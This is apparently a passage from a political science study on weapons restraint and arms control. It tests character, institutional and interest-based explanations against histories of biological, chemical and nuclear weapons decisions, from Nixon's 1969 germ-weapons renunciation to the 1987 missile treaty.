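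The inspection problem that Coe and Vaynman describe explains why rivals rarely reach arms control agreements, but not why they sometimes do. In her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman argues that domestic political uncertainty, created by a change of leader or by social unrest, can make agreement between adversaries possible. According to the New Books Network's summary, states may hedge against this uncertainty with a lightly monitored agreement or take a calculated risk on one with intensive verification. Her evidence includes a quantitative analysis of agreements and a long case study of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

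When a government does not know what its rival will do next, it makes sense to hedge with a lightly monitored agreement. Such an agreement reveals few secrets, so the government loses little if the rival's new leader proves hostile. Intensive verification reveals more, but it is also a good way to find out whether a supposedly changed rival really has changed.

On this theory, a change of leader can lead to an institution that outlasts the new leader. The new leader need not be a better person than the predecessor, because other states' uncertainty makes the agreement possible. Researchers could distinguish this theory from the character account by checking whether agreements also follow the arrival of hard-liners, or unrest that leaves the same leader in place.

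A leader who sincerely wants an agreement may be badly placed to get one. *Ratification Premium* examines the old idea that only a hawk like Richard Nixon could have made the opening to China, because nobody could accuse him of weakness. It notes that earlier research is divided, with some studies finding that leaders acted against type and others that they did what their reputations would suggest. If doves face a political disadvantage at home, the number of treaties a leader concludes is a poor measure of how much that leader wanted peace.

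Vaynman's theory also makes it harder to estimate the effects of treaties. CSIS suggests using an instrumental variable, something that pushes states into a treaty but affects their weapons programmes in no other way. Leaders' natural deaths are unpredictable and, if Vaynman is right, sometimes lead to agreements, but they are not a suitable instrument because a new leader can also cut or expand a weapons programme directly. A fall in arming after a leader's death could therefore be due to the treaty, the new leader or both.

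### The charge that arms control fails when most needed

Sceptics argue that arms control is valuable only when relations between rivals are bad, but that rivals can agree on it only when relations are good. If they are right, most agreements merely reflect good relations that already existed. States can also use treaties to compete even as they cooperate. *The Purposes of Arms Control* cites the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, whose supporters pursued disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time.

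In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) reply that states have signed agreements in bad times as well as good. Their main example is the 1987 missile treaty, which the superpowers negotiated amid considerable tension. By the time they signed it, however, Mikhail Gorbachev had been in power for more than two years and Soviet policy was changing, so a sceptic could fairly attribute the treaty to improving relations. Egel and Vaynman argue more convincingly that negotiations often last for years, through good relations and bad, so a government that waits for relations to improve before starting may miss its opportunity.

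They also dispute the view that cheating ruins arms control. The Soviet Union violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and it violated the second SALT agreement by developing the SS-25 missile and encrypting test data. Neither agreement collapsed, and the two sides negotiated new ones before Moscow addressed the violations in 1989. Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead many other states to use them, and North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not lead many others to rush to acquire nuclear weapons.

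This last observation is in some tension with Kaplow's finding that violations encourage more violations. Both can be true if the effect is modest, or if most members would tolerate much more cheating than has occurred.

An agreement that one party is violating may still be worth keeping for the information it provides. The Open Skies Treaty allowed members to fly over each other's territory. The United States had doubted Russian compliance since at least 2010, but Egel and Vaynman say that information from the flights was critical to the American response to Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014. The Trump administration later withdrew from the treaty, citing Russian violations, and lost this source of information.

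Egel and Vaynman also claim that agreements reached in calm periods can reduce danger after relations worsen. They cite the military confidence-building measures that European states adopted around the end of the Cold War. Those measures may have prevented accidents, but they could not stop the Russian government once it had decided on war, and it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a year after the article appeared.

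### Leaving under threat

Withdrawals test whether a commitment holds once it becomes burdensome. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons, and revoked its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2023) called both steps setbacks for arms control and warned that vulnerable states might now want nuclear weapons, or a nuclear-armed protector, to avoid being invaded as Ukraine was.

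The landmine ban is a clearer test because several states faced the same threat. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, citing the danger from Russia. Russia had never joined, so these countries had given up a useful defensive weapon without any promise from the neighbour they feared most. Five governments with different leaders and parties made the same choice within a few months, which suggests that the threat mattered more than any leader's character. The interest account explains these withdrawals well, but it explains Norway's decision less well, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the convention.

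The convention did affect how the five states left. They had to give six months' notice, so their withdrawal was public before they could lawfully lay mines. A state at war when its notice expires remains bound until the war ends, a rule meant to keep states from leaving during wartime. Ukraine therefore could not withdraw while at war, but the rule failed to hold it to the convention. In 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention's operation, although the text does not provide for suspension.

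None of the five states left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although they faced the same threat. Mines are cheap, and an ally may welcome them on an exposed border. A Polish or Finnish nuclear weapon would take years to build, and the country could lose its allies' support before it was ready. That support may become less reliable. The Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* attributes past success partly to unity among the nuclear powers and partly to the security that members believed the treaty gave them. It cites weakening alliances and an American retreat from multilateralism as reasons why more states might now reconsider.

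## Case histories of biological and chemical weapons

A government's private papers can sometimes show why it gave up a weapons programme, which counting programmes cannot do. The American decision to abandon biological weapons in 1969 is unusually well documented because the government has since declassified both the advice President Richard Nixon received and the minutes of the meeting where he discussed it. Biological weapons spread disease through living organisms such as anthrax bacteria, whereas chemical weapons such as nerve gas poison people directly. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited using either in war, but it let states make and store them, and the United States had never ratified it.

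### Nixon's renunciation in 1969

Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, requested a review of biological and chemical weapons policy. In April 1969 he told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that he expected growing criticism of these weapons, according to Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. Kissinger agreed, and Nixon authorised a study in May. Laird had reason to expect criticism, since American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and thousands of sheep had died in 1968 near an Army testing ground in Utah. Britain had also proposed a treaty against biological weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarises a warning from the American ambassador to the United Nations that his delegation would have considerable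 difficulty without a settled policy.

That October, the staff of the National Security Council summarised the agencies' findings. A small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict or confine the effects. Victims might not recognise an attack or be able to identify the attacker. Retaliating with biological weapons would take too long, and in an all-out war nuclear weapons would probably make them unnecessary. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility" and that the political costs of keeping them would be unacceptable. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, favoured research for defence only.

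When the Council met on 18 November, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the programme. According to the minutes in Mauroni (2014), *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, he said that it cost only $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems, and that the plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could begin production within 30 days but would take two to three years to reopen if it closed. He also thought that being unable to respond to an attack would be a catastrophe. Yet he expected the United States to respond with massive conventional or nuclear force, and he admitted that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, pointed out that an enemy's germs might take two weeks to incubate and American retaliation another two. Laird said that biological weapons did not deter anyone.

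Secretary of State William Rogers told the meeting that there was not much disagreement. Time's *Defense* overstated the dispute when it reported that Nixon had "rebuffed the generals' argument".

In 1969 President Nixon renounced all biological weapons and limited future work on them to defence. He kept lethal chemical weapons for retaliation, promised never to use them first, and asked the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol. The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), also abolished the term "chemical and biological warfare". Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird had pressed for dropping the term because people who opposed germ warfare tended to oppose chemical weapons too. He considered chemical weapons necessary for deterrence, and renouncing biological weapons helped him protect the chemical arsenal.

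### What the decision owed to Nixon

Nixon's case is awkward for explanations based on leaders' character, since few people cite him for his virtue. He did give moral reasons in public, saying in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that germ weapons might cause global epidemics and harm future generations. But he used the phrase "repugnant to the conscience of mankind" only for chemical weapons. The United States had about 30,000 tons of these and meant to keep a stockpile.

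In private, Nixon paid close attention to presentation. He told the National Security Council that he wanted a positive statement showing "the right leadership". The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved as much, and he thought the news would give "our house liberals something to think about". Wampler finds it remarkable that neither Nixon's nor Kissinger's memoirs mention the decision. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Byron, 2012), an article for the Richard Nixon Foundation, presents the treaty that followed as part of Nixon's lifelong pursuit of peace. He may well have wanted both peace and public approval.

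Better evidence comes from comparing the weapons Nixon gave up with those he kept. On the same day, he renounced biological weapons, which his advisers thought useless, and kept chemical weapons, which they thought deterred the Soviet Union. He also kept tear gas, which helped American troops in Vietnam, although many governments believed that its unrestricted use violated the Geneva Protocol. His character was the same in all three decisions, but the outcome varied with military usefulness. Germs can spread far beyond a battlefield, which makes them morally worse than gas but also makes them poor weapons, so either conscience or military judgement could explain why he gave up germs and kept gas. Military judgement better explains his decision to keep tear gas.

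Uselessness alone does not explain the renunciation, however. Governments keep many programmes of doubtful value that cost $7 million a year, and Nixon could have let this one run down quietly. The programme was a liability mainly because voters, scientists and foreign governments objected to it on moral grounds. Nixon could respond to this political pressure without sharing their objections. In the terms used earlier, the norm against germ warfare acted on him from outside.

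Another president with the same advice would probably have made the same choice, since the Defense Department, the State Department and the science adviser all recommended it. Earlier presidents had left the programme alone, though, and Nixon called his review the first thorough one at presidential level. He may deserve credit for ordering it and acting on the result within six months, but this is evidence of good administration, not necessarily of conscience.

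Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's who campaigned against these weapons for years, is a better candidate for the character account. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* lists unpublished papers he wrote for Kissinger. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits him with Nixon's further decision, in February 1970, to give up toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Conviction may explain why Meselson persisted, but the studies he gave Kissinger appealed to interest, arguing that biological weapons were risky and of little use. The toxin decision was also militarily easy. The Army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, yet the only toxin the Joint Chiefs thought worth further research was one that incapacitated people without killing them.

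### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

A later president could have reversed Nixon's decision. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, turned that decision into a binding commitment. Members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins except in types and quantities justified for peaceful or protective purposes.

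The Convention has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) says that members are supposed to resolve suspicions by consulting one another. They can also complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials knew about the problem from the start, since a senior arms control official had told the US National Security Council in November 1969 that an inspection scheme would be difficult to devise. They could tolerate the omission because the United States had already given up biological weapons and did not plan to retaliate with them if attacked. In terms of what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, the treaty was shallow for the United States, which promised to do what it was already doing, but very deep for any member that still had a programme.

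The Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme and expanded it after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that did secret military work under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Estimates of the whole programme's workforce in the late 1980s run from about 30,000 to more than 60,000 people at dozens of sites. They worked on plague, smallpox and anthrax, and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

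The first strong clue was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials protested but could not inspect the site, and Meselson at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet collapse, he led a team there that mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

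The scale of the programme became clear only when insiders left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. That year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had violated the treaty and ordered it to end. He also acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which had happened while he was the Communist Party chief there. Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit suspect sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them.

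The interest account does not easily explain this history. Both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, which was one of the main American reasons for thinking biological weapons redundant, yet the United States abandoned them while the Soviet Union built an industry around them. An observer who knew only their strategic positions in 1972 would have predicted similar decisions. Soviet generals may have seen uses for biological weapons that American generals did not, such as killing the survivors of a nuclear war, but using that to explain the programme comes close to inferring the interest from the behaviour.

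Suspicion partly explains why the Soviet biological weapons program grew after Nixon renounced such weapons. Wampler describes how the Soviets came to suspect that the United States had never really stopped its own program. A retired American general had written in 1964 that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe, and defensive research left room to study attack. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. Nobody could inspect American compliance, so the renunciation did little to reassure the Soviets. But suspicion cannot explain everything, because Biopreparat was already growing before the committee reported.

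Domestic institutions explain more of the difference between American and Soviet conduct than leaders' character does. American officials had to answer to Congress, newspapers and scientists who were free to protest, which made even a small programme politically risky. When the CIA broke the rule, a legislative committee exposed it within about five years. No Soviet committee could do this, and the much larger Soviet violation stayed hidden for almost two decades. The Soviet programme continued under Leonid Brezhnev and three successors, and it reached its greatest size under Mikhail Gorbachev, who is often praised for accepting missile inspections. Yeltsin stopped all or most of it, but he had taken over a bankrupt state that was seeking Western help, and defectors were making denial pointless.

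### The failed protocol of 2001

After these revelations, members of the Convention tried to strengthen it. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol under which states would declare their biodefence sites and most dangerous laboratories, accept occasional visits, and submit to an investigation if another member accused them. By the spring of 2001 the chairman had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. In July the administration of George W. Bush, six months into office, rejected it, and the negotiations collapsed.

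The administration said it doubted that the protocol could establish whether a state was complying, and feared that visits would expose defensive research and American companies' confidential business information. Both concerns reflect the trade-off between transparency and security. A vaccine factory has most of the equipment needed to make a germ weapon, so inspectors would have to look closely and might still miss a weapons program.

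Critics of the decision, including many scientists and arms control analysts, reasonably answered the first objection by arguing that even visits that missed a small laboratory might have found something on the scale of Biopreparat. A state that had to keep its programme small enough to hide would also have a less dangerous one. The second objection was harder to answer, particularly after The New York Times reported in September 2001 on classified American germ weapons research that the government considered defensive but foreign inspectors might have considered a violation.

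Bush's election may not fully explain the outcome. President Clinton had supported a protocol, but his agencies disagreed about it, and the pharmaceutical industry was already objecting to intrusive visits. A successor more like Clinton might have kept negotiating and asked for changes, but it is much less certain that the Senate would have ratified the result.

### Chemical weapons under inspection

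In the mid-1970s an American National Security Council paper stated that no international limits on chemical weapons could be reliably verified. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, nevertheless set such limits and provided for their verification. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and they must declare and destroy any they have.

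The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks these declarations. Its inspectors routinely visit declared weapons sites and some civilian factories that handle relevant chemicals, and watch the destruction of stockpiles. A member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. That state may cover equipment or restrict inspectors' access to protect unrelated secrets. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared the embarrassment of finding nothing, or an inspection of their own sites in return.

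By July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last declared chemical munitions, inspectors had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than 72,000 tonnes. The contrast with the Soviet germ programme suggests that inspection makes a difference, but the technology also differs. Armies need chemical agents in large quantities, whereas Wheeler described the American biological stockpile in pounds. Thousands of tons of nerve gas in steel shells are much easier to find, count and burn than a freezer of bacteria that a laboratory can grow again.

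The largest owners had also begun to lose interest before the treaty took effect. Mauroni notes that Ronald Reagan persuaded Congress to restart production and that his successor, George H. W. Bush, cancelled the programme in anticipation of the treaty. As vice president in 1983, Bush had twice cast the deciding vote in the Senate for producing new nerve-gas weapons. He may have voted out of loyalty to Reagan, but the end of the Cold War is a more likely reason for his reversal than a change in his character. The treaty's effect is clearest in the destruction of the weapons, which took 26 years, cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, and continued under presidents of both parties while relations with Russia deteriorated. Without a binding obligation, some of those presidents would probably have spent the money on something else.

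Syria's government wanted to keep its chemical weapons and joined the Convention under threat. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and the United States threatened air strikes. President Bashar al-Assad then joined the Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, which left the country by mid-2014 under international supervision. But he did not declare everything, and OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017 and several times dropped chlorine, which is legal to keep for water treatment.

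Members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, including its vote, but the OPCW cannot force a state to comply. Only the Security Council could have done that, and Russia protected Assad there. Inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. Still, Assad lost most of his nerve agent during a civil war he was desperate to win. He might have killed many more people with 1,300 tonnes than he did with chlorine and what he had hidden. The threat of force got inspectors into Syria, and the treaty supplied an organisation that knew what to do there.

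### Military culture in the Second World War

If rules restrain states, clear and widely accepted rules should hold better than vague ones. Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, tested this on poison gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships, and the bombing of civilians, all of which governments had tried to limit before the Second World War. The study concerns the use of weapons, so it is only indirect evidence about building them. It is useful because the same governments, under the same leaders and in the same war, kept one limit and broke the others.

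In the Second World War, the strength of the rules on a weapon did not predict whether governments would restrain its use. Nearly fifty states, including Germany, had accepted detailed rules for submarines, which could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its crew and passengers in a place of safety. Germany abandoned these rules within months of the outbreak of war, and the United States within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Governments had never adopted a treaty on bombing cities, yet Britain and Germany avoided deliberate attacks on each other's cities for the first months of the war. The Geneva Protocol on gas had no inspectors, and many members reserved the right to retaliate, but none of the main powers used gas on the battlefields of Europe.

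Legro found a better explanation in organisational culture, meaning a military service's beliefs about how it should fight. The German navy saw the submarine as a weapon against trade, so it pushed to remove the restrictions on submarine warfare, even when Hitler at first hesitated for political reasons. The British navy favoured battleships and had less use for submarine raids on merchant ships. Britain's air force had built its identity around the strategic bomber and was eager to try it. Armies on both sides disliked gas, which slowed their own troops and did not fit their plans. In July 1944, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas. They advised against it, and he reluctantly dropped the idea.

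Fear of retaliation is the obvious rival explanation for restraint with gas, because both sides had large stocks of it. Wheeler made this argument to Nixon in 1969, when he said that nobody had ever started using chemical weapons against a country that also had them. Franklin Roosevelt's record fits this explanation too, since he adamantly opposed using chemical weapons except as a deterrent, yet his administration oversaw the largest expansion of their production in American history. Deterrence explains the submarine case less well, because Germany could expect retaliation there too, although Britain had more to lose because it depended far more on shipping. Military culture may also partly reflect interest, since German admirals who could not match the British battle fleet had good reason to believe in submarines.

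Military culture can also shape the rules. *Most humane of all weapons*, a study of American airpower, argues that air officers adopted the moral language of sparing civilians to justify the precision bombing they already favoured. This shifted attention from how many civilians died to how carefully the bombers aimed. If this is right, even a military doctrine that agrees with a moral norm is weak evidence that the norm caused the restraint.

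Legro's explanation also fits the later history of germ weapons. No American service had built its plans or careers around them, so Nixon faced little resistance when he gave them up. In the Soviet Union, tens of thousands of jobs came to depend on the programme, and Gorbachev and Yeltsin both had trouble controlling it. Organisational culture fits none of the three accounts completely. It outlasts individual leaders, as an institution does, but it isn't legally binding, and Legro's officers were loyal to a way of fighting more than to a moral principle.

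The table rates how well each account explains the outcome. "Strong" means that the outcome would probably have been different without that factor.

| Case | Leader's character | Institutions | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States renounces biological weapons, 1969 | Weak. Nixon kept the weapons his advisers thought useful. | Moderate. No treaty required it, but Congress and an open press raised the political cost of refusing. | Strong. Germs had little military value beside nuclear weapons. |
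| Soviet Union expands its programme after 1972 | Weak. It continued under leaders as different as Brezhnev and Gorbachev. | Strong. The treaty had no inspectors, and nobody at home could expose the violation. | Weak. The Soviet nuclear arsenal should have made germs redundant. |
| United States rejects the verification protocol, 2001 | Weak. A new president made the decision, but the objections predated him. | Moderate. Agencies and industry had opposed intrusive visits. | Strong. Visits threatened secrets and offered doubtful assurance. |
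| United States and Russia destroy their chemical weapons | Weak. Bush first supported production and later cancelled it. | Strong. The treaty kept an expensive task going for 26 years. | Strong. The end of the Cold War made the weapons less useful. |
| Syria surrenders most of its stockpile and hides the rest | Weak. Assad gave up only what he had to. | Moderate. Inspectors removed what he declared but could not stop further attacks. | Strong. He joined to avoid American air strikes. |
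| Limits on gas, submarines and bombing in the Second World War | Weak. Military chiefs talked Churchill out of using gas. | Weak for written rules, strong for military culture. | Moderate. Fear of retaliation explains gas better than submarines. |

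## Case histories of nuclear weapons

The United States lost little by giving up germ weapons because it had nuclear weapons to fall back on. Nuclear weapons are a harder test of restraint, since few leaders able to build them have thought them useless. A leader's contribution can again be judged by what the likely alternative leaders wanted and whether the restraint outlasted the leader.

### South Africa dismantles its bombs

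F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989 and ordered an end to its nuclear weapons programme that November. The country had six bombs and had started on a seventh. *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (Van Wyk and Möser, 2019) reconstructs the decision from archives and interviews. The government had planned to keep the bombs secret, reveal them privately to the United States if South Africa came under serious threat, and announce them publicly, perhaps with a test, if the United States still did not help. It had never planned to use them in battle.

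When de Klerk disclosed the programme to Parliament in March 1993, he said he had ended it because regional threats had declined (CIA, *South Africa*, 1993). South Africa had feared the Soviet Union, whose Cuban allies were fighting South African troops in Angola. In December 1988 the governments involved signed accords that gave Namibia independence and began the withdrawal of foreign troops, so the danger was already shrinking when de Klerk took office. But Liberman, in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (2001), drew on dozens of interviews with South African policymakers and judged the original threat too remote to explain well why South Africa built the bombs. If so, the threat's decline cannot be the whole reason South Africa destroyed them.

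De Klerk also claimed a moral motive. He said he had disliked the programme since he learned of it as a minister, and that it was "unspeakable" to think of destroying a city in a neighbouring country. In a 2017 interview he added that the changed situation had left possible opponents without arguments, which implies that he already wanted to scrap the bombs and could do so once the war ended. This may be true, but he said it long after the event. By some accounts he had sat on the small cabinet committee that ran the programme from 1978, and a record of him objecting there would be much stronger evidence.

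The moral arguments in the files come from the Department of Foreign Affairs. In September 1988, a year before de Klerk's presidency, the department argued that spending so much on nuclear weapons while South Africans had pressing social needs created a moral and political dilemma. It also asked whom anyone could use such a weapon against in the open, sparsely populated spaces of Africa, and warned that revealing the bombs might provoke the superpowers to act against them. The state arms company and the Atomic Energy Corporation still wanted to continue the program. By late 1989 both had changed their minds, and de Klerk recalled that nobody argued forcefully against him.

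A less flattering explanation is that South Africa's white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a black one. The Los Angeles Times editorial *A First in the Age of the Atom* suggested this as soon as the programme became public. According to South African History Online, most participants later denied it, and the surviving records do not settle it. But participants had good reason to deny a discreditable motive. In November 1989, after a lunch with the Atomic Energy Corporation, a Foreign Affairs official noted that the corporation wanted South Africa to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty quickly in case the African National Congress (ANC) took power. Niel Barnard, then head of the intelligence service, also said he had worried about the ANC inheriting the bombs. Neither statement proves that de Klerk shared the fear.

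Another president would probably also have given up South Africa's nuclear weapons, though perhaps more slowly. F. W. de Klerk had narrowly beaten the finance minister, Barend du Plessis, for the leadership of the governing party after a stroke weakened President P. W. Botha. Du Plessis would have faced the same peace settlement, sanctions and advice. In July 1988 even Botha's government had asked for talks about joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although Botha kept close control of the security services and might have bargained for years. De Klerk's contribution was probably to act quickly and to destroy the entire programme.

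South Africa dismantled its bombs in secret before inspectors arrived, so inspectors did not cause the decision. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, workers removed walls and broke up the concrete floor of the uranium-processing room so that the government could plausibly deny the programme. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and the first inspectors came that November, sixteen months before de Klerk disclosed the programme. Inspectors confirmed the dismantling between April and August 1993.

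The restraint has lasted more than thirty years under the party that replaced him. Onderco and Van Wyk (2019), in *Birth of a norm champion*, describe how the new government came to support making the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995. In 2019, South Africa ratified the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. But it has kept some of the means of rearming. In 2015, according to NTI, it still held about 185 pounds of highly enriched uranium, the explosive material used in its bombs.

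### India under Morarji Desai

Morarji Desai, a follower of Mahatma Gandhi who opposed nuclear weapons on moral grounds, became prime minister of India in 1977, three years after its first nuclear explosion. In June 1978 he publicly committed India to restraint, telling the United Nations General Assembly that it would not make nuclear weapons even if the rest of the world did. This restraint was unilateral, and China, India's neighbour and recent enemy, already had the bomb.

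In 1979 Desai's government learned that Pakistan was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant. K. Subrahmanyam, then a senior intelligence official, later recalled that three of the five ministers who discussed the news favoured work on a weapon, while Desai and his foreign minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, opposed it. One man's recollection is weak evidence, but it bears on what another prime minister might have done, because two of those three ministers were Desai's rivals for the premiership. One of them, Charan Singh, succeeded him that July and within weeks said publicly that India might have to reconsider its policy if Pakistan built a bomb.

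Desai's policy did not bind his successors, because he had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the grounds that it let five countries keep their weapons. Indira Gandhi returned to power in 1980, approved preparations for another test a few years later and then cancelled it. In 1988 her son Rajiv presented the United Nations with a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons, and by most accounts he authorised Indian scientists to build deliverable ones soon afterwards. P. V. Narasimha Rao came close to testing in 1995, but American satellites spotted the preparations and the American government pressed him to stop. In May 1998 India tested five devices on the orders of Vajpayee, who had sided with Desai in 1979, by Subrahmanyam's account.

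Desai's personal effect was real but hard to see from outside, because India carried out no nuclear tests between 1974 and 1998, either under him, who detested the bomb, or under prime ministers who wanted it. The prime ministers differed in the secret work they permitted. Vajpayee's reversal also shows why opposition to a weapon at one time is weak evidence of a stable disposition. By 1998 Pakistan could build a bomb too, and Vajpayee led a nationalist party that had promised to make India a nuclear power. Hymans would attribute the decision to Vajpayee's view of the nation.

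### The 1963 test ban

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had spent more than four years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year. The Americans, who had once asked for twenty, now asked for seven. An article in War on the Rocks points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

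The gap between seven inspections and three could matter. Suppose 70 tremors a year look suspicious, a figure chosen only for illustration, and inspectors pick among them at random. Seven inspections would have a 10% chance of catching a single secret test, and three would have about a 4% chance. If there were five secret tests that year, the chances of catching at least one would be 42% and 20%, respectively. In the earlier two-state game, any detection rate above one-third deterred even a leader without scruples. By that standard, seven inspections would deter a series of five tests but three would not, and neither number would deter a single test. In practice, inspectors would do better than this by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

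Each inspection was also a chance to spy, and this trade-off between transparency and security obstructed later agreements too. Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections because he believed this would satisfy Washington, and that he had looked foolish when it did not. Kennedy faced senators who thought even seven were too few. That summer the two leaders settled for a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The treaty did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

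Another American president would probably have signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, as Kennedy did. Dwight Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, but the Soviet Union rejected it, as it rejected a similar Anglo-American draft in 1962. Admirers of Kennedy and Khrushchev argue that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 sobered both men, and in June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. But Khrushchev was the one who changed his mind about a ban, and he had reasons other than conscience. His scientists had just finished a large series of atmospheric tests, and he was quarrelling openly with China, which had not yet tested a bomb and would find it harder to do so if the world condemned such tests.

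The treaty outlasted both leaders. Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office eleven months later, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain have not tested in the atmosphere since signing it. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Selection explains part of this contrast, because France and China stayed out in order to keep testing. The treaty was also shallow in the sense Downs and colleagues use, since both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after 1963, all underground, than they had before.

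### From Reykjavik to the 1987 missile treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986 and discussed abolishing all ballistic missiles, and even all nuclear weapons. They failed to agree because Gorbachev insisted on confining work on Reagan's planned missile defences to the laboratory. In February 1987 he dropped this condition for a deal on intermediate-range missiles. That December the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846.

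People who credit the two leaders point out that Reagan disliked relying on mutual destruction even before he became president, and that Gorbachev spoke often of the danger of nuclear war, especially after the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986. But the proposal to reduce these missiles to zero began as a tactic. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that hawkish administrations sometimes have to appear to pursue arms control so that Congress will pay for new weapons. This was one reason Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, persuaded Reagan to propose zero in November 1981. Reagan may have been more sincere about it than Perle. The American offer stood for six years, so the question is why the Soviet government accepted it.

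The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth attribute the wider Soviet retreat of those years mainly to economic decline. Growth had been slowing since the 1970s, the armed forces consumed a large share of national income, and even conservative generals could see the country falling behind in technology. Robert English, a historian of Soviet thought, replies that the Soviet Union could have responded to decline in other ways, including repression at home and continued confrontation abroad. He argues that Gorbachev and his advisers chose accommodation because of ideas they had developed over many years.

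English's argument is the more convincing one about this treaty. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union from 1982 to 1984, faced much the same stagnation, and his negotiators walked out of the missile talks in November 1983. Gorbachev's main rivals in the Politburo, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, had shown little interest in radical change. The treaty also saved little money, since the Soviet Union had already built the missiles and now had to pay to destroy them. Economic decline gave any Soviet leader a reason to seek better relations with the West, but it did not require one to give up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans did. Reagan's choice also mattered, because another Republican president might have hesitated to accept his own side's offer. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger publicly warned in 1987 that removing the missiles could weaken the defence of Western Europe.

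Gorbachev's influence does not show that his moral character mattered. The Soviet germ-weapons programme was at its largest in the same years, although historians disagree about how much detail he knew. His government kept its nuclear arms commitments, which foreigners could check, while breaking its promise not to develop germ weapons, which they could not check. A leader with firm moral principles would be expected to keep both promises.

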